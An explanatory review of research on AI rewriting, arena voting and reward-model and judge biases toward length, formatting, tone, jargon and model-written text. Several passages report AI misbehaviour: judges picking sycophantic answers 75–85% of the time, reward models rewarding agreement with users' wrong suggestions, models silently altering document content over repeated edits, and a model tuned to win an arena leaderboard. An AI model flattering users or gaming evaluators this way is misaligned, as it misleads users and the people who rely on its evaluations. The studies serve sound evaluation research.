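Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for topic, formality and whether the writer is for or against. A formal essay in favour of self-driving cars might be (9, 4, 1). A version that reversed the conclusion and kept everything else would be (9, 4, −1), and its cosine similarity to the original would be about 0.98. A casual version with the same conclusion, (9, 1, 1), would score only about 0.95. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers that aren't so neatly labelled, but they can also rate a text with the opposite conclusion as closer to the original than one with a different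 tone.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a close paraphrase about a polar bear study that may boost the fight against obesity. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

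The polar bear example is an unusually bad case. Among pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the second sentence scored higher than the negation 77% of the time. But when people rated the pair as only roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time.

A similarity score of 0.9 means little until we know what the same model gives to two unrelated texts. Some of Cao's models gave at least 0.6 even to pairs that people had rated as being about different things.

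Cao tested single sentences. In an essay, the conclusion may be one sentence in thirty, so reversing it would probably affect the score even less. The embedding may still contain the information, since Cao improved the detection of negation just by giving more weight to some of the embedding's numbers, but standard scores don't do this.

A high score is good evidence that a rewrite has stayed on topic, but only weak evidence that it makes the same claims. Abdulhai and colleagues' arrows have the same weakness, since they could reflect a change of style as well as opinion. Having people list the claims in each draft and check them against the revision would answer the question much better than either measure.

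### Long documents

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) checked the contents of documents more directly. They gave models an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merging the files back into one in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document.

This method can't handle open requests such as "improve the writing style". Laban and colleagues exclude such requests because they have many acceptable results and no unique way to reverse the edit. Their study therefore measures how well models preserve content when the instructions are precise. An open request could put the content at either more or less risk.

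For each of 52 kinds of document, the researchers wrote a program to score how closely the final version's content matched the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms would not.

The test covered 19 models. Three leading ones scored between 94% and 97% after two edits. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 72%, so they had damaged about a quarter of the content on average.

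About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points at once, rather than from many small errors. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading ones mainly altered it. A wrong figure in an otherwise tidy table is much easier to overlook than a missing paragraph.

After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) but only 60% on documents of about 10,000. Ana's message is far shorter than either, and the edits in the test were demanding. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 15% on the main test. Newer models probably do less damage, but someone who asks a model to tidy up a long report should still check the numbers.

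Laban and colleagues also tested whether simpler scores would have caught the damage. They asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely each final document matched the original in meaning. Among documents whose length had changed little, its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the scores from the specialized programs, and so explained only about 22% of the variation in them. Embedding similarity did worse. Both methods tended to overrate damaged documents, because these still looked much like the originals. So the problem Cao found in single sentences also seems to affect documents of several pages.

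### Does the writer's feeling survive?

How strongly a writer feels is also part of the message, and the studies appear to disagree on this point. In Abdulhai and colleagues' editing experiment, the models increased positive words by 37–54%, words associated with trust by 17–53% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own changes were typically under 5%. The models' changes were larger without the expert's comments. Van Nuenen also found more emotion words after rewriting.

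*When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Warwick Business School had a language model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral. Negative feeling weakened somewhat more, so the average tweet became slightly more positive. The tweets still moved towards neutral when the researchers told the model to preserve the sentiment, asked it to concentrate on grammar or switched to a more advanced model. They found the same pattern in thousands of product reviews.

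Both findings can be true, because a text can contain more emotional words and express less emotion. For example, a model might turn the invented review "This kettle is rubbish, I HATE it!!" into "I was disappointed by this kettle, which proved unreliable and frustrating to use." The rewrite has three negative words and the original has two, but the customer sounds plainly angrier in the original. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a list, whereas the Warwick team measured overall tone. A text with fewer pronouns and more adjectives also has more room for words from any such list, positive or negative.

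Some of the fading may be a statistical artefact. Software that measures sentiment makes mistakes, and the tweets with the most extreme scores will include some that it misjudged. Paraphrases of those tweets, even by a person, would tend to score closer to the middle. Comparing the model's paraphrases with human ones would help show how much of the fading is due to the model. The artefact wouldn't explain why the average tweet became more positive.

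The Warwick team also repeated an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected sentiment in tweets about climate change, using the paraphrased tweets instead of the originals. Several relationships kept their direction, but some effects weakened, and the statistical importance of certain factors changed.

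## What do people reward when they vote between two answers?

Rewriting studies show what models change, but few measure whether anyone likes the result. The largest public collections of human preferences come from arenas, websites where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, Arena then uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking.

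Suppose Ana asks two models in an arena how long a landlord has to repair a boiler. One replies in three sentences. The other fills a page with headings, bold deadlines and a bulleted list of steps. If Ana picks the second answer, we can't tell from her vote whether she needed the steps or just thought the page looked more thorough.

These votes concern answers to questions, not edits of the voter's own text. Ana's vote on boiler law doesn't show whether she would want her message to Mr Doyle to be longer, and she would hardly want bold type in it. Voters in an arena also have no original text to compare with, so they can't vote to leave it unchanged. The votes are still relevant to open improvement requests because developers train chat models on similar preference data, but applying them to editing involves a guess.

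### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, ranked higher on Chatbot Arena than several larger models that many users thought were better. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, tested whether presentation could explain this. It introduced style control, which adds measured features such as length and bold text to the ranking model to separate their association with votes from that of other factors.

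The calculation starts by measuring a feature, such as length in tokens, in both answers. If answer A has *a* tokens and answer B has *b*, the relative difference is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a relative difference of 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their relative difference is 20 / 60, or about 0.33. This fits what a reader would notice, since the first two answers look equally long, while one answer in the second pair is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then rescaled the relative differences so that 1 means one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers on the site.

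The rescaled difference, *z*, goes into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the two models' scores, *x* and *y*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *x* − *y* + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *c* is the coefficient of one feature. A single fit to the votes estimates both the scores and the coefficients. A model's adjusted score predicts how often that model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

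The coefficient for length was 0.249, where zero would mean that a feature made no difference to the predictions. A lead of one standard deviation in length therefore multiplies the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by e^0.249, or about 1.28. If the two models are otherwise equal, the longer answer wins 56% of the time instead of 50%.

The other coefficients were far smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, they rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length.

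When the calculation included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Presentation clearly contributed to the surprising ranking, though LMSYS warned that this didn't prove voters were being misled. For example, an answer that works through each step of a reasoning problem is longer but also more likely to be right.

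### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the calculation. A Gemini model sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
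| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but even the largest coefficient for tone was less than a fifth of the one for length. Emoji made almost no difference once the calculation included tone and formatting.

The effect looks much larger in the unadjusted win rates, which also include any advantage that cheerful models had in length or quality. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to roast them and would be poorly served by a polite answer.

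*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed votes from the same site with a method that lets preferences vary with the request. Voters again preferred a positive tone to a neutral one, and they strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. Complex language made answers about mathematics or code more likely to win votes, but made answers to most requests for practical guidance less likely to. The longer words that models use in rewrites may therefore please some readers and put off others.

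Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and style. Meta had tuned the Llama model for this kind of contest. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena described it as customized "to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control became the leaderboard's default view the following month.

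### 137,000 votes in French

The most detailed analysis of style in arena votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses data from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The paper uses the 137,293 votes on French conversations in which the voter picked a winner. Its main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 of these, with answers from 116 models. Some users kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers measured only the text on the screen at the time of the vote.

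They used LMSYS's method with one important change. They took the plain difference between two answers, such as 200 tokens, instead of the relative difference, so their coefficients can't be compared directly with those from Chatbot Arena. They also reported each result as a change in the odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
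|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Almost every figure shrinks from left to right. The figure for lists falls most steeply, from 16.8% to almost nothing, because answers with lists tend to be long and to contain bold text and headers. Bold text keeps a clear association of its own. The last column covers only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the fall for bold text, whose figure on those same votes was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language.

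The measure of vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a 50-word window that moves through the answer. It is almost unrelated to total length, and a voter has to read the answer to notice it. With the measure that van Nuenen used for rewritten stories, the association was 12.7%. So French voters tended to favour the more varied vocabulary that models bring to a text, at least in answers to questions. It is unclear whether they liked the wording itself, because an answer that covers more specific points will also use more different words.

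The figures for length and variety are less reliable than they appear, because the calculation also included a cruder measure of variety, the share of distinct words in the whole answer. This share falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Its association with winning was −26.3%, and part of that presumably reflects length, so the 8.3% for length may be too low. The two measures of variety also overlap but have opposite signs, which can happen when a calculation has to divide one signal between two related features, so the 16.8% for variety may be somewhat too high.

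Two of the three readability formulas the researchers tried showed no significant association with votes, and the third showed only a small one. Average sentence length didn't matter either.

### What these odds mean for one vote

Suppose two models are equally good and their answers differ in only one respect. Without that difference, each would win half the time, which is odds of 1. The French figures for a lead of one standard deviation then work out as follows:

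| Lead of one standard deviation in | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.083 | 52.0% |
| Bold text | 1.110 | 52.6% |
| Vocabulary variety | 1.168 | 53.9% |
| All three | 1.404 | 58.4% |

The chance of winning is the odds divided by the odds plus 1, so for bold text it is 1.110 / 2.110 = 52.6%. The combined odds are the product of the three odds, 1.083 × 1.110 × 1.168 = 1.404.

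No single feature changes more than 4 votes in 100, and all three together change about 8. That effect is too small to make up for a bad answer, but it can move a model many places on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, switching style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

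### Where bold text helps less

About 11% of the French votes came after two or more questions from the user. For these votes, the association with bold text was 3.1%, compared with 15.8% for votes after a single question. The association with vocabulary variety fell less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers help voters find the important parts of an answer, and that this matters less once voters have seen how each model handles follow-ups. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or tastes.

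The type of request matters too. The researchers sorted opening questions by keyword and repeated the formatting analysis for each group. These figures don't adjust for length or language:

| Request | Votes | Bold text | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9% | −0.2% |
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% | +0.9% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1% | +11.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +5.5% |

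Writing and translation requests are the most like requests for an edit. Users normally supply the text for a translation, and in that group the association between bold text and winning votes is negative, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Emoji did better in writing requests than in most others, perhaps because people were asking for social media posts. The keywords used to group the questions are a rough tool that nobody has checked against human labels, and about a third of the questions fitted no group. The writing group probably also mixes new texts with revisions. Still, the results suggest that voters who want a piece of text care less about bold type than voters who want advice.

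### Other arenas, other voters

Huang and colleagues built their arena for an unusual experiment, in which ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point. Attendees at a conference in San Francisco and visitors online then voted on the results. After this first round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it before a second round. The researchers used the relative differences from LMSYS's formula, so the coefficients can be set side by side, with 95% intervals in brackets:

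| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The coefficient for bold text went from 0.223 to zero within weeks. The intervals are wide, and with only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, a lot of this could be noise. Lists are the exception, because in both rounds even the low end of the interval is above the Chatbot Arena value. So the order of the features depends on the voters, their questions and the competing models, and isn't a stable fact about human taste.

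Longer answers have a more consistent advantage. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collects votes in a more natural setting. Its chat application occasionally interrupts a conversation to show the user a second model's reply next to the current one's. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (The two figures don't add up to 100% because of ties.)

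In specialist arenas, how strongly voters favor longer answers depends on who is voting and what they asked. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Its coefficient for length was 0.334, but only 0.156 when the user wanted to look up a fact. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on questions about scientific literature, and removed formatting from the answers before the vote. Its coefficient for length was 0.141. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 58% of the time in Search Arena and 53.5% in SciArena.

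The two sites differ even more on citations. In Search Arena, answers with more citations tended to win, and it hardly mattered whether the cited page supported the claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. In SciArena, it was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. The researchers voting there apparently noticed when a source didn't support the claim, or at least preferred answers whose sources did. It probably helped that they were voting on questions in their own fields.

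### Is a longer answer a better one?

Many people who work with these rankings treat the preference for length as a bias that style control removes. Goedecke, a critic of arena rankings, argues that style can fool people who ask a question just to compare responses, while people trying to debug code will end up using whichever model helps them fix it fastest. LMArena views human preferences in general more favourably, and thinks it is good when developers tune their models to what millions of people prefer.

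The irrelevant citations are probably the best evidence for bias, since a source that doesn't support the claim can't make an answer more reliable. But the answers with these citations may still have been better in other ways.

Such figures can easily mislead. For example, Scale AI found that users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. Users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, as Scale AI suggests, or the slower replies may have been better in some way that the calculation missed. Caoui found that reasoning models, which take longer to reply, were less popular than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to their slowness. Scale AI's and Caoui's explanations conflict, and votes alone can't show which is right.

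Other results fit the idea that length is a sign of completeness. In the French data, a lead in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. We would expect this if extra text helps until the question has been answered and adds little afterwards. The lower coefficient for length on factual lookups in Search Arena also fits, because complete answers to these questions are often short.

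RSI Arena's second round has examples for both sides. One model's answers had a median length of 61 tokens, and it came last. After its agent saw the votes and retrained it, the median rose to 508 tokens, and its gap to a reference model trained by NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35. These ratings adjust for length and formatting (style control), so the longer answers were probably better in other respects too. Another model's median fell from 519 tokens to 305. With style control, it stayed level with the reference model. Without style control, it went from 21 points behind to 93, so its shorter answers may have lost it votes even though they were no worse. One of the agents concluded that length was "the only lever" after looking at its votes.

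If style control removed only bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests and covered 38 of their models. Its correlation with the French ranking was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, though never by enough to rule out chance. The full adjustment lowered it on six.

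In RSI Arena's first round, the correlation between human ratings and progress on benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second round, it was 0.19 without style control and 0.30 with it. With only ten models, neither difference means much.

These comparisons don't show that the preference for longer, more formatted answers is justified either. Most of the benchmarks check whether a final answer is correct, so they don't measure the benefit of a clear layout or a helpful explanation. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose rankings changed so much on the live site. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings because the gap between them shows how much a model's place depends on presentation, though it doesn't show which place the model deserves.

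All of these studies are observational. None of them changed only the formatting of an answer, so bold text may have won votes by itself, or models that answer well may also use more of it. In the French data, models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. An experiment could isolate the effect of bold text by showing some voters an answer with it and others the same answer without it. Length would be harder to test, because adding words nearly always adds some content, even if it's only padding.

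## What do reward models and model judges count as better?

Unlike arena votes, paired answers that differ mainly in one feature can isolate that feature's effect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and model judges on such pairs for five features, and had people choose between the same answers.

The features were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A vague answer touches on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about them. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to the user more than the facts or the work justify.

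The texts were answers to questions, so the study doesn't quite match Ana's message. But the judges' instructions were almost as open as her request. The judges had to choose the better response without being told in what respect. The reward models had no instructions.

### Changing one feature at a time

GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature. For length, the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

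If the longer version were compared with the original, it might win because of its new wording rather than its length. Van Nuenen found that even a bare request to rewrite a story changes its vocabulary and punctuation. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the longer version to make it shorter, and compared the two rewrites. Most of the rewriter's habits should appear in both and cancel out.

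The effects of rewriting may not cancel completely, because the short version has been through the rewriter twice and the long one only once. Some features are also hard to change without changing others. For example, the paper's longer answer about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling and a target of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

The study used 100 questions per feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were online workers, except for vagueness, where they were three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about.

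### Skew and miscalibration

Skew is how often a judge prefers the version in which one feature has been exaggerated. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's on the same pair. For each pair, let *m* be 1 if the model picks the exaggerated version and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* be the same for the human majority. Over *N* pairs,

skew = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *N*

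miscalibration = (|*m*₁ − *h*₁| + |*m*₂ − *h*₂| + … + |*m*ₙ − *h*ₙ|) / *N*

Here is an invented example with ten pairs, each containing a long and a short answer:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks long (*m*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People pick long (*h*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

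The model's skew is 7/10, or 70%, and the people's is 40%. They disagree on five pairs, so miscalibration is 50%.

A second model might pick the long answer only in pairs 4 to 7. It picks long answers as often as people do, so its skew is also 40%, but it disagrees with them on eight of the ten pairs. The target for skew is therefore whatever people's skew is, which may be far from 50%, and the target for miscalibration is zero.

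### Lists, jargon and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, called Skywork. These are the averages:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 44% or less |
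| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% |

(The paper gives no exact miscalibration for length, but the average over the five features is 39.4%, which leaves at most 44%.)

Structure is the only feature on which the reward models and people roughly agree. Both nearly always chose the more structured version, and they mostly did so in the same pairs. People's choices therefore give some support to a model's default of turning paragraphs into lists, at least for answers to questions.

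The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so they showed almost no preference about jargon, while people rejected it in four pairs out of five. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, these rates alone would have led them to disagree on about 49% of pairs. The actual disagreement was higher, so there is no evidence that the reward models could tell when jargon was appropriate.

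The reward models did worse on vagueness, where they tended to favour the vaguer version even though people disliked it. In one pair, people chose an answer that explained in technical detail how researchers generate clarification questions, while the preference model chose one that listed broad headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges".

Low agreement among the raters weakens the evidence on length. According to the paper's agreement figures, the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority. Three people choosing at random between two options would be unanimous 25% of the time, although these raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Three other raters might well have produced a different majority on many pairs, so some of the models' miscalibration on length is disagreement among people. The gap in skew, 60%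 against 34%, is harder to explain this way.

The three model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models slightly less often. So the reward models' scores don't fully account for a finished chat model's preferences.

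### What the reward models learned from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen, averaged over the features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of a feature, while the reward model was considerably more likely to choose it.

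The case of jargon suggests how this could happen. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with expertise, so people who reward the expertise also choose the jargon. In the experiment, the jargon came without any extra expertise, and people mostly rejected it. Training only on ordinary answers gives a reward model little evidence for separating the two. This explanation is plausible, but an imbalance of 54 to 46 is small, and the comparison alone can't show that the imbalance caused the reward models' choices.

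### Have newer reward models improved?

One of those four reward models has a successor from the same developer, also built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested both on JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 kinds of bias. For most features, they took pairs in which people had preferred one answer, removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. They then counted how often a model that had been right switched to the worse answer:

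| Feature added to the worse answer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Assertive tone | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Specific-looking detail | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Emotional tone | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Sycophancy | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Citations and authorities | 6.6% | 3.6% |

Nearly everything fell, often by more than half. Zhou and colleagues credit larger and cleaner preference data. Sycophancy didn't move at all.

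Among the prompted judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched 35.2% of the time across all the biases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.2%. Some biases still swayed capable judges. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, switched 30.5% of the time when the worse answer was longer. All the prompted judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

In JudgeBiasBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the sycophantic answer only 8.1% of the time, yet it was one of the three judges that heavily favoured sycophancy in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. JudgeBiasBench measures whether a feature can outweigh a real difference in quality. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the two versions were supposed to be equally good apart from the feature, so even a mild preference could determine which one a judge chose. An open improvement request is often closer to the second case. For example, a slight preference is enough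 to choose between the firm, warm and formal versions of Ana's message.

Reward models differ in whether they favor longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer with a correct one, then padded the correct answer from about 171 words to 477. Padding helped the correct answer with the oldest reward model, consistent with a preference for length. It hurt the correct answer with several newer models, which sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when trying to remove the earlier preference for length.

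But Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *BiasReducer* that reward models still favored longer answers. They searched 140,000 arena votes for cases in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other, had at least as much formatting, and lost. On 1,000 such pairs, five reward models agreed with the voter only 32.8% of the time on average. One of the five, from the same newer Skywork family that Fein and colleagues found to penalize length, agreed only 22.9% of the time.

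This test set deliberately collects cases where the longer answer lost. Longer answers win more often than they lose in arenas, so a reward model that had learned this correctly would do badly on the set. The 32.8% is therefore not an overall error rate, but it does show that these reward models are poor at telling when a plainer answer is better.

Both results can be true because they involve different kinds of length. Padding a solution to a school problem adds nothing new, while the longer of two arena answers usually covers more material. Newer reward models may have learned to penalize padding while still rewarding coverage. This fits Fein and colleagues' data, in which one of the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher on a broader benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27.

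Two other preferences persisted in all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The models gave lower scores to answers that opened with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", even when the answers were correct. They also often preferred answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, on questions they got right when the user suggested nothing. The rate ranged from 24% to 63% and was highest for the oldest model.

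### Do judges favour text written by models?

If Ana shows a model her message next to a model's polished version, it may prefer the polished one just because a model wrote it. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested for a similar preference by pairing product descriptions and research abstracts written by people with versions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They then asked models which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review.

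A later version of the study, published in 2025, added film summaries and more models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a reanalysis, reports that all five models in that version chose the product with GPT-4's description 77–95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for abstracts in the 2024 version, where research assistants chose GPT-4's abstract 60% of the time and all but one of the models chose it 70–82% of the time. GPT-4 may simply write good abstracts, but that doesn't explain the models' preference for its product descriptions.

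A separate question is whether a model favours its own writing over that of other models. Żatuchin compared how often each model chose descriptions it had written itself with how often it chose those by the other four. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. These models seem to share a taste for model prose in general, with at most a small extra preference for their own. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier.)

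Newer evidence on whether judges favour their own models' writing is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges compared feedback on stories. Gemma and Llama favoured feedback from their own model families by 3.8 and 2.6 points more than other judges did, while Qwen marked its own family's feedback down by 2.8 points.

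Some early reports exaggerated judges' preference for their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model which prefers its own answers to a weak model's may just be right. Style seems to account for part of the remaining self-preference. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of story constraints, which have no writing style, and self-preference disappeared. It came back when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true.

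Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested revision directly by offering models corrections that a program had confirmed, such as adding a required keyword. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. With only 85 drafts, the difference could easily be chance. The study found no sign that models resist corrections to their own work when a program can check the fix, but most of what Ana might want changed can't be checked that way.

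Models' shared taste is the bigger problem for research on editing. A model used to judge whether a rewrite improved a person's text may favour the rewrite from the start, and switching to another company's model may not help much.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases they had found. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. They used between 500 and 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature, in some cases with extra arena examples. The changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

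| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining on the counterexamples reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed scores on a general test of reward models, which is a decent result for so few examples. But every counterexample trains the reward model to rate the answer with the feature as worse. The reward models had already matched people's preference for structure, and retraining pushed them away from it.

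Even the success with jargon is less complete than it looks. After retraining, the reward models chose jargon in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people did. If their choices were still unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 34% of pairs, and the actual disagreement, based on the reported figures, was at least 33%. The reward models had learned to avoid jargon, but they may not have learned to recognize when people want it.

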